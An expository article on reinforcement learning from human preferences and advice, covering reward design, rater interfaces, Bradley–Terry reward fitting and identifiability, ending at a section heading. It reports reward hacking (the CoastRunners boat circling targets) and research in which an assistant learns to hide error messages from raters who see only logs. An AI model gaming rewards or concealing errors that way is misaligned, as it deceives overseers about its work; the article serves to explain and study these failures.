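# Learning from human preferences and from advice in reinforcement learning

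## The setting: rewards, preferences and advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Somebody has to specify the reward. The rules of chess almost settle it, since a win can count as plus one. Household robots, cars in city traffic and programs that write summaries have no such built-in score, and engineers who write a reward by hand often get behaviour they did not want.

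A reinforcement learner can learn from people's preferences or from their advice. With preferences, people compare pairs of things the learner has done and pick the better one, and an algorithm infers from many such choices what to reward. With advice, people tell the learner directly which action to take next or what matters in the task. Advice is the older idea. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) cites John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a program that could learn by being told. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. Learning from preferences has since become better known, largely because developers use it to train language models.

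### The loop

At every time step, the learner (also called the "agent") observes the current state of its environment, such as a robot's position or the text written so far, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

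A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It gives every available action a probability in each state; a policy that always does the same thing in the same state is just the case where one action has probability 1. Following a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, and a short clip of a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

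return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the second, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally. The learner tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over any randomness in the policy and the environment.

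A value function gives the return that a learner can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return if the learner takes a particular action in that state and follows the policy afterwards. A learner with an accurate Q-function for the best policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. The difference between reward and value matters when people grade actions, because someone who calls an action "good" may mean that it was good in itself or that it leads to good results later.

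### Three routes across a room

A toy problem makes these terms concrete, and later sections compute with it. A robot has to cross a room by one of three routes. Route A takes 4 steps, 2 of them on a rug. Route B takes 6 steps and route C takes 8, and neither touches the rug. Every step earns a reward of −w₁, and a step on the rug costs a further w₂. The two weights, both positive, stand for how much the owner minds delay and how much she minds wheels on the rug. The robot does not know them. Nothing in the room happens by chance and γ is 1, so the returns are:

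- Route A: −4w₁ − 2w₂
- Route B: −6w₁
- Route C: −8w₁

If the robot is two steps along route B and its policy is to carry on, the value of its state is −4w₁.

Route B is always better than C. Route A takes two fewer steps than B but two more rug steps, so A is better when w₂ is smaller than w₁, and B is better when w₂ is larger. A is better than C as long as w₂ is less than twice w₁.

| Weights | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Order |
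|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 | −5 | −6 | −8 | A, B, C |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1.5 | −7 | −6 | −8 | B, A, C |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3 | −10 | −6 | −8 | B, C, A |

Only the ratio of the weights matters for the order. Doubling both doubles every return and leaves the ranking as it was.

### Why written rewards go wrong

An engineer could guess the weights. If she penalizes steps but forgets the rug, w₂ is zero in her reward function and the robot will always take route A, however much the owner minds. In a room this small someone would notice and add the missing term, but the omission is harder to see in larger tasks.

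The usual example of reward hacking is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts, researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that it would track the informal goal of finishing the race. But the score came from hitting targets along the course, and the learner found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that reading the reward function would not have exposed the fault, because the same reward would probably not have led to the circling if the lagoon had been absent or the targets placed a little differently.

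*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four difficulties with rewards, one of which is reward hacking. The second is that a reward often has to guide the learner as well as define the goal. In the dungeon game NetHack, for instance, winning is easy to detect but so rare that a reward for winning alone gives the learner no guidance. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping, and these can change which behaviour scores best. The third is that some events should never happen, whatever else is gained, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment problem. Standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to choose an arbitrary finite one. The fourth is that a task may have several aims with no known way to weigh them against each other. In the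 room example, the owner may be quite sure that she prefers route B to route A without knowing w₁ and w₂.

In practice, designers write a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for what they want, then train a learner on it, observe its behaviour and edit the proxy by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this routine and proposes using people's comparisons to edit the proxy instead. Whether human judgement solves the problem of flawed proxies is disputed, as Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge, since a learner can exploit a human judge's errors as well as gaps in a formula.

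### Four things a person can give

Suppose the owner wants to help the robot. She can compare, grade, advise or demonstrate.

A preference is a judgement that one behaviour is better than another. For example, the owner watches recordings of routes A and B and picks B. Wirth and colleagues write such a judgement as τ₁ ≻ τ₂, where τ stands for a trajectory, and they model it as a random draw because people make mistakes. They also allow for indifference and for pairs that a person cannot rank, perhaps because one route is quicker and the other tidier. People can also compare single states or actions, and their survey shows how to reduce these comparisons to comparisons of trajectories. A preference alone does not show whether B is slightly better than A or far better.

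Evaluative feedback grades a single action or behaviour without comparing it to another. For example, the owner watches route A and gives it 3 out of 10 or presses a thumbs-down button. Najar and Chetouani list several other forms: numbers between −1 and 1, "correct" or "wrong", spoken praise, gestures and signals from electrodes on the scalp. A grade resembles a reward, but according to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a grade comes from someone who observes the learner, while a reward function belongs to the environment. The grader has to recognise whether an action was right, but does not have to know how to solve the task. However, without a second behaviour for comparison, she must keep her own scale consistent, which Kaufmann and colleagues regard as a heavy burden.

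Advice is a statement of what to do or what matters, made without performing the task. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by whether the person intends to evaluate, instruct or describe. "Turn left here" is an instruction, while "Stay off the rug" is a description that names no action for any particular moment and applies to routes the robot has never tried. The paper gives a similar household example, in which a robot holding a mop should avoid walking over the carpet.

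Instructions range from specific to general. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022), simulated learners sometimes receive the exact next action. In other cases they receive a compass direction, the coordinates of a waypoint, or a subgoal in words, such as "Open the blue door". The experimenters give the exact action at every time step and less specific advice, such as waypoints, less often.

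In a demonstration, the person performs the task for the learner to copy. For example, the owner steers the robot along route B by remote control. Metz and colleagues classify demonstration as instruction, but there is good reason to separate it from advice, because the person must be able to do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner that copies struggles to outperform the person it copies, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

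### What "advice" means, and to whom

The literature uses the word "advice" in conflicting senses. Najar and Chetouani use it most broadly, for any teaching signal that a teacher can communicate "without executing the task". This includes instructions, general rules, corrections and grades. It also includes preferences between trajectories, which they treat as a form of evaluative feedback. *Human Engagement* uses the word similarly, calling critique "evaluative advice" and the suggestion of an action "informative" advice. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a definition this broad includes all of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

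Other researchers use "advice" only for telling the learner what to do. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), the teacher either advises one of the task's actions or stays silent at each step, and the student always follows the advice. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) caps the number of times advice can be given because attention and communication are limited in the real world, so the main question becomes when to give it.

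Wirth and colleagues instead distinguish learning from advice and preference-based reinforcement learning by the role the feedback plays. On their account, a learner that takes advice already has a numeric reward, and the advice, which may itself consist of preferences, only speeds up its learning. In preference-based reinforcement learning, comparisons are the main source of feedback, and the learner has no numeric reward to rely on.

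From here on, "advice" is used in the narrower sense of a statement about what to do or what matters, which excludes comparisons and grades. This is still somewhat broader than naming the next action, since it includes descriptions like "stay off the rug". The broad sense is coherent and suits a survey of everything a teacher might communicate, but it is poorly suited to asking when a person should compare and when she should advise, because it counts comparing as advising. The distinction also matters when reading experiments, since a paper that reports gains from "human advice" may have tested only thumbs up and thumbs down.

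The label RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is used about as loosely. Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to ten types of feedback, including action advice and natural language. Metz and colleagues note that many people treat it as a synonym for learning from preferences, which in work on language models usually means fitting a reward model to comparisons.

### From the person to the policy

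Comparisons usually train the policy indirectly, through a reward function. The robot tries some routes, and the owner compares recordings of them in pairs. An algorithm then fits a reward function to her choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference in return between two routes into the probability that she will pick one over the other. In the room example, this means estimating w₁ and w₂ from answers such as "B over A". Next, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the fitted reward as if it were the true one. The owner then compares routes from the new policy, and the fitting and training repeat.

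Fitting a reward function first lets engineers use standard supervised learning and test the function separately from the policy. The robot can also keep practising against the fitted reward while the owner is busy. The drawback, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, is that the algorithm fits the reward function to explain comparisons but then uses it to train a policy, and a function that explains comparisons well may be bad for training. Some methods skip the reward function and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, an option that Wirth and colleagues already described in 2017.

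A learner can take advice directly. Najar and Chetouani describe this with a five-step scheme from the early 1980s, in which the system receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, puts it into a usable form, integrates it with its existing knowledge, and evaluates it. For "turn left", the conversion is trivial if the robot has an action called left. "Stay off the rug" is harder, because the conversion has to specify which patches of floor count as rug and whether one wheel on the fringe breaks the rule. The mapping from a signal to the behaviours it stands for is called its grounding.

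Once grounded, advice can alter the learner's reward, value function, policy or next choice of action, so learning from advice can overlap with learning from preferences. A designer could treat "stay off the rug" as evidence that w₂ is large and let the robot work out the route, in which case it would still drive over the rug if the way round were long enough. Or she could forbid rug steps outright, and the robot would never drive onto the rug, even if it lay across the only doorway.

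## Collecting comparisons from people

Before the robot's owner compares anything, a designer has to decide what to put on her screen, which replies to accept and which of the many possible pairs to ask her about. For a product with many users, the designer also has to decide whom to ask.

### What to show

Raters can compare single actions, single states, short segments or whole episodes. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes action comparisons as precise but demanding, because the rater has to know how each action will turn out in the long run. If a robot is supposed to stay off a rug, for example, a move towards the rug is only bad if the robot then drives onto it. When comparing states, the rater doesn't have to think about actions. Whole episodes are the easiest to judge because the rater can see the result, but her choice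 doesn't show which steps made one episode better than the other.

Segments are a compromise because they take less effort to watch than full episodes and narrow down which steps mattered, but the rater has to guess what happens after the segment ends. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another compromise, in which the rater judges single steps but sees a batch from one episode for some context. They also note that people struggle to compare segments that begin in different situations or come from different tasks.

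With language models, the rater usually sees a prompt and two answers. Often the prompt has no factually correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Lambert also points out that even when facts are involved, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. It can still contain a mistake that both answers share.

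### Which replies to allow

The simplest interface makes the rater choose between the left and right clips. Many interfaces add a "tie" button, which counts as half a vote for each side, and an "incomparable" button, which removes the pair from the data. Some researchers leave out ties because they consider them rare. Others let the rater use a slider to show how strongly she prefers one clip, which recovers some of the information lost in a simple choice.

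The rater can also pick the best of several options or rank them all. A full ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and the rater reads the prompt only once, which helps when texts are long. But ranking is harder than choosing between two answers. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work spent 21 minutes with each of two tools, one for comparing groups of behaviours and an ordinary pairwise one. Policies trained on the group comparisons earned an average reward of 1043, against 648 for the pairwise comparisons, and did better in seven of ten sessions. All but one of the participants also gave more preferences with the group tool, so some of the gain may come from having more labels. The study had only ten sessions, all with specialists, so it is unclear whether untrained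 raters would benefit as much.

### Who judges

Robotics researchers often collect comparisons from a handful of volunteers. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the comparisons for the most popular language models. Developers also use feedback from ordinary users. Experts can catch errors that others miss, but they are expensive, and their preferences may differ from those of the system's users.

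Another language model can also judge the answers. This AI labeller is given the prompt and both answers, sometimes with written principles to apply, and chooses one. Lambert regards AI feedback as a proven way to improve performance that needs careful tuning, and says the balance of human and AI preference data used for the latest models is unknown. AI labels are cheap, but if one model labels everything, any bias it has affects the whole dataset. Repeating the labelling with the same model won't remove the bias, and agreement between two copies of the model is weak evidence that a label is right.

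Kaufmann and colleagues review psychological research suggesting that people often form a preference while answering rather than recall one they already had. The wording of the question, the order of the pairs and the rater's fatigue can change the answer, and raters may give more weight to the beginning and end of a video than to the middle. Lambert adds that preferences can shift over a long labelling session, while the usual methods treat each label as independent.

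### Measuring agreement

The simplest check is to give two raters the same pairs and count how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If each picks the left-hand clip half the time, they would agree on 50 pairs by chance, and κ is 0.6. If each picks it 80 percent of the time, chance agreement rises to 68 pairs (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and κ falls to about 0.38.

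Raters who want the same thing can still disagree often, so low agreement does not prove that their preferences differ. If two owners both have the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5, route B has a return of −6 and route A has −7 for each of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each owner then has a 73 percent chance of picking B, and the two agree only 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61 percent, of the time.

Showing a rater the same pair twice helps to tell whether raters disagree because their answers are noisy or because their preferences differ. If she agrees with herself about as often as she agrees with another rater, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If she nearly always repeats her answer but often contradicts the other rater, their preferences probably differ. Some time should pass between the two showings, or she may just remember her first answer. Lambert still considers it an open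 question whether to treat disagreement as noise or as information.

### Simulated raters

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often test algorithms on a program that plays the rater. The program knows the true reward of a standard task and uses it to choose between clips. Because a program that never errs is unrealistic, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around several kinds of imperfect rater. Each one scores a segment of H steps by its rewards r₁ to r_H and then chooses with some randomness:

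score = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(score₁ − score₂)))

The rater is reliable when β is large and chooses at random when β = 0. A discount γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip, the reverse of its usual effect.

| Simulated rater | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β → ∞, γ = 1 | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Noisy | β = 1 | Errs more often when the returns are close |
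| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Gives a reward ten steps before the end about a third of its full weight |
| Mistaken | 10% error rate | Reverses one label in ten, however clear the case |
| Skipping | Minimum return | Discards the pair if both clips are poor |
| Tying | Minimum difference | Calls a tie if the returns are close |

Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying raters and often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On a hard task with a four-legged walker, the skipping and tying raters were more useful than the perfect one. This supports letting people skip a comparison or call it a tie, since a forced choice between two nearly equal clips makes a trivial difference look like a real preference.

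These simulated raters make only the errors that somebody programmed, and critics also say that the field relies too much on simulation. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves. In *Decomposition and Foresight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that unsolved real-world problems come with no simulated teacher. This objection seems right to me in principle, because a simulated rater needs a reward function, and researchers ask people for comparisons because they don't have one. Researchers still use simulated raters, however. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts the B-Pref error models to good-or-bad labels on single clips.

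How much this matters depends on the task. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared crowd workers' labels with synthetic ones on simulated standing, walking and running. The synthetic labels were a good substitute in some circumstances, and policies could perform similarly even when the two sets of labels did not agree closely. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. The gap was larger on one walking dataset, where the score was 90.8 with human labels and 108.1 with scripted ones. Four people from outside robotics labelled the robot-arm tasks.

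People also care about things that the benchmark's reward leaves out. Eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Five volunteers compared robot clips in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), and in some ambiguous pairs most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. However, the interface displayed each clip's true return as a tiebreaker, so the study is not a clean test of unaided human judgement.

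### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A learner can produce far more pairs than anyone could label. The simplest way to choose which ones to label is to draw them at random. A common alternative is to train several reward models (an ensemble) on the existing labels and ask people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most.

Expected information gain makes the idea exact. Suppose there are two candidate reward models, both equally likely to be right, and each predicts the probability that the owner will pick the first clip. The uncertainty in a yes-or-no answer with probability p, measured in bits, is its entropy:

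H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected gain from asking is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

If the owner compares two identical trips along route B, both models predict 0.5. The average prediction is also 0.5, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Her answer is unpredictable, but it gives no information about which model is right. If she instead compares routes A and B, the models disagree. The one in which she hardly minds the rug predicts 0.95 for A, and the one in which she minds it a lot predicts 0.05. The average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each prediction has an entropy of only about 0.29 bits. The gain is about 0.71 bits, and her answer raises the probability of the model it supports from 50 to 95 percent.

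Some algorithms instead pick the pairs with the highest average entropy. In this example they would choose the two identical trips, which score 1 bit against 0.29. Kaufmann and colleagues criticise the method because it favours the questions that people find hardest to answer. Yet in Lee and colleagues' tests on the four-legged walker, entropy and ensemble disagreement both beat random selection, even though the simulated rater judged more of the selected pairs to be ties. This may be because a half-trained model often predicts 0.5 only because it has not yet learned the preference, in which case the answer is informative. Random selection has done comparably well in other experiments, including some of the 2017 work that brought deep learning to preference learning, and no method is known to be best in every setting.

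Questions should make good use of the owner's time as well as being informative. She shouldn't have to answer questions about behaviour that the current policy will never produce, answer ten near-identical questions in one batch, or wait while the computer searches for the perfect pair. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses existing algorithms' need for a person in every round of learning by updating less often and using experimental design to select informative queries. *CRED* (2026) tested query selection with 25 people, who answered only six comparisons per task. It measured the accuracy of the learned reward, the participants' workload, and how easy they found the choices.

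### Raters who differ for unrecorded reasons

More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they do not help when the answers depend on something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users are in this group and lose 1 unit of benefit from the information, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Including it gives an average benefit of 3.2 units per user. But in 80 percent of the comparisons, users prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the fitted reward is higher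 for that answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

For example, a manufacturer might pool answers from many households, of which 60 percent rank the three routes A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

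| Route | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Route B wins, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda-like rules. B may still be a sensible compromise, as nobody ranks it last. More awkwardly, the ranking of two routes depends on whether anyone saw a third. If the manufacturer never shows route C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 percent claim to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.4 and A wins.

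Even with this averaging, the fitted reward ranks the options by their average benefit when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option in the same way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may be affecting the comparisons. They tested the method on a public dataset in which half the comparisons are based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

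| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version judges each answer by the 1st percentile of its range. The improvement comes from this caution, since the distributional model did worse than the standard one without it. The test scored ready-made pairs of answers and did not involve training a chatbot and attacking it. Caution suits a case where one group of labels indicates harm, but it does not settle whose preferences should count when users simply want different things. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* instead handles such differences by sorting users into clusters.

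### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

A rater can only judge what she sees. Suppose the owner's weights are again w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5, so that route B (−6) is better than route A (−7), but her camera covers only the doorway where the robot arrives. When the robot arrives after four steps, she thinks there is a probability q that it found a short way round the rug, which would be worth −4. She therefore estimates its return as −4q − 7(1 − q), or −7 + 3q. If q is above one third, this estimate exceeds −6, so she will tend to prefer route A, which crosses her rug, and labelling more arrivals will reinforce the error.

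Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem by assuming that raters choose according to the return they expect, given their beliefs about what they could not see. In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. If the rater is not suspicious enough of a log without errors, training favours hiding the errors over leaving them visible.

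Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with the truly best policy, the learned policy looks better to raters and makes them overestimate its return by more. The term describes only the effect on raters, so the policy need not intend to deceive. They also define an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the policy has a lower true return than the best policy but raters underestimate it less. For instance, an installation may by default print nothing when it succeeds, but a rater who distrusts silence will favour a policy that prints a long report, even though she would rather not read it. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that raters rank top but is not truly best must show at least one of the two faults relative to a truly best policy that raters would not rank top.

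An algorithm could try to account for what the rater can't see by modelling what she believes when she sees a given log. In small experiments with simulated raters, this led to the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method failed, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, even infinite data reveals only the rater's average opinion of the two cases, and a reward function that strongly favours suppression can fit her answers perfectly. The algorithm also needs to know her beliefs, which vary from person to person, although small errors about them matter little when the comparisons leave no such ambiguity.

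Designers can instead improve what raters see, for example by paying for some full inspections alongside many cheap partial ones. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters query the policy about the parts they did not see, but there is not yet a reliable way to find out what a model represents about the world and express it in human terms.

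## Turning comparisons into a reward function

Most researchers turn raters' choices into rewards with a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to choices between one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, using a neural network to compute the rewards. Papers from 2026 still start from this formula.

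### The Bradley–Terry model

Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the rewards in two clips. The model assumes that a rater picks the first clip with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Chess ratings work in a similar way, as Christiano and colleagues point out, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. The formula also runs backwards, from how often people choose a clip to the difference in reward:

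R₁ − R₂ = ln(P / (1 − P))

Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so the algorithm looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual answers most probable. Let μ be 1 if the rater picked the first clip and 0 if she picked the second. The model gives her answer a probability of P in one case and 1 − P in the other. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The result is the cross-entropy loss:

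loss = −Σ [μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)]

If the model gives a 90 percent probability that the rater will prefer the first clip, her answer adds 0.11 to the loss when she picks that clip and 2.30 when she picks the other. Training raises the total predicted reward for the clip she picked and lowers the total for the one she rejected. The size of the gradient on each total is 1 minus the probability the model gave to her answer, so unlikely answers change the rewards most. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

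The network scores single steps, but raters judge whole clips, so one answer doesn't show which steps mattered. The network learns this over many answers, because the steps people dislike appear repeatedly in the clips they reject.

### Fitting the room by hand

Suppose that ten raters compare routes B and A and eight of them choose B, and that nine out of ten choose B over C. Nobody compares A with C. Eight out of ten means odds of 4 to 1, and nine out of ten means odds of 9 to 1. Putting in the returns from the room example gives two equations:

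R_B − R_A = 2w₂ − 2w₁ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

R_B − R_C = 2w₁ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

The second equation gives w₁ ≈ 1.10, and the first then gives w₂ ≈ 1.79. The fitted returns are about −7.98 for A, −6.59 for B and −8.79 for C. A's return is 0.81 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 69 percent of raters would choose A over C. The model can also score routes that nobody has tried. A route with five steps, one of them on the rug, would score −7.28, between A and B.

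With two unknown weights and two observed percentages, the fit is exact. A neural network with millions of parameters and thousands of conflicting answers has no such shortcut and has to reduce the loss step by step. The loss for a few candidate weights shows what it is searching through:

| Weights | Predicted share for B over A | Predicted share for B over C | Loss over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
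| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.86 |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 | 27% | 88% | 14.40 |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1.5 | 73% | 88% | 8.40 |
| w₁ = 1.10, w₂ = 1.79 | 80% | 90% | 8.25 |

The data clearly rule out an owner who hardly minds the rug, but they barely separate the last two rows. The answers are only about 1.16 times as probable under the best weights as under w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5. Twenty answers are enough to show that the owner minds a rug step more than a plain delay, but not how much more.

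If all ten raters had chosen B over C, the odds would be infinite and the loss would keep falling as w₁ grew. Engineers usually keep w₁ from growing without limit by using regularisation, a penalty on large parameters.

Raters also make mistakes, even on obvious comparisons. In the plain model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward widens, but Christiano and colleagues thought a constant error rate more realistic. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. With this assumption, the same twenty answers give w₁ ≈ 1.42 and w₂ ≈ 2.22. The weights grow because random error now accounts for some of the dissenting votes. The change also caps the loss from any single answer at ln 20, or about 3.0, whereas in the plain model one absurd answer about a very unequal pair can dominate the total loss.

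### What the answers leave open

Adding 100 to the return of every route leaves the differences between routes unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The raters' answers therefore can't show whether route B is good or merely the least bad. This is harmless if the robot has to take one of the three routes.

Adding a constant to every step is more dangerous. If raters only compare clips of equal length, the constant cancels here too, so the data cannot determine it. But whole trips differ in length. Adding 2 to each step's reward in the fitted room changes the returns to 0.02 for A, 5.41 for B and 7.21 for C. The robot then prefers the longest route, and would get an even higher return by never arriving. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) report in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this problem badly damaged their experiments until they added a workaround.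 The room example avoids this problem because its raters compared complete routes of different lengths.

One way around the problem is to make every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this for a different reason. The end of an episode can reveal the task, since a walking robot's episode, for example, normally stops when it falls over. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the learner had to discover. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed-length episodes are so common in this field partly because the usual method does badly without them.

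The scale of the rewards is also uncertain. Suppose the formula multiplies the difference in return by the rater's reliability β, as it did for the simulated raters. The answers then determine only the products β × w₁ ≈ 1.10 and β × w₂ ≈ 1.79. The weights are those above if β is 1, and 0.55 and 0.90 if β is 2. Their ratio is 1.63 either way, so the robot chooses the same route. The scale matters once the designer adds a term with its own units, such as a penalty for battery use or for moving the policy away from a reference policy (the KL penalty).

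In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains even with unlimited data. They assume that raters compare returns and that any noise in their answers follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β.

| Data in unlimited supply | What it leaves open |
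|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards for transitions the learner cannot reach |
| Noise-free comparisons of clips | Also the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are zero |
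| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least potential shaping, the scale, and rewards for unreachable transitions |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where Φ(s) is a number assigned to each state s. This never changes which policies are best. In the room, for example, the agent could get 5 extra points for reaching the halfway mark and 5 fewer for leaving it, so the total for every trip stays the same.

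Surprisingly, the table shows that noisy raters reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect rater who ranks the routes B, A, C shows only that w₂ lies between w₁ and 2w₁. Raters who split 80 to 20 and 90 to 10 also reveal how large the differences between the routes are. When outcomes depend on chance, choosing the best policy may require this information. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. A perfect rater who compares outcomes ranks the prize above 0 and 0 above the loss whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is worth 11.

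Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise. The coin-toss adjustment above raised w₁ from 1.10 to 1.42 without any new answers. The order of the fitted rewards is therefore more reliable than their sizes.

If the robot stays in the environment where people compared its behaviour, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because every reward function that fits the data leads to an equally good policy. Noise-free comparisons are an exception, as the gamble shows. Moving the robot to a new environment is riskier. If a door was locked whenever people watched the robot, no comparison involved driving through it, so the reward for doing so could be anything. Once someone unlocks the door, the robot's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises. The problem is worse for rewards learned from demonstrations, which, according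 to Skalse and colleagues, can be almost unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the new environment.

### Do people compare returns?

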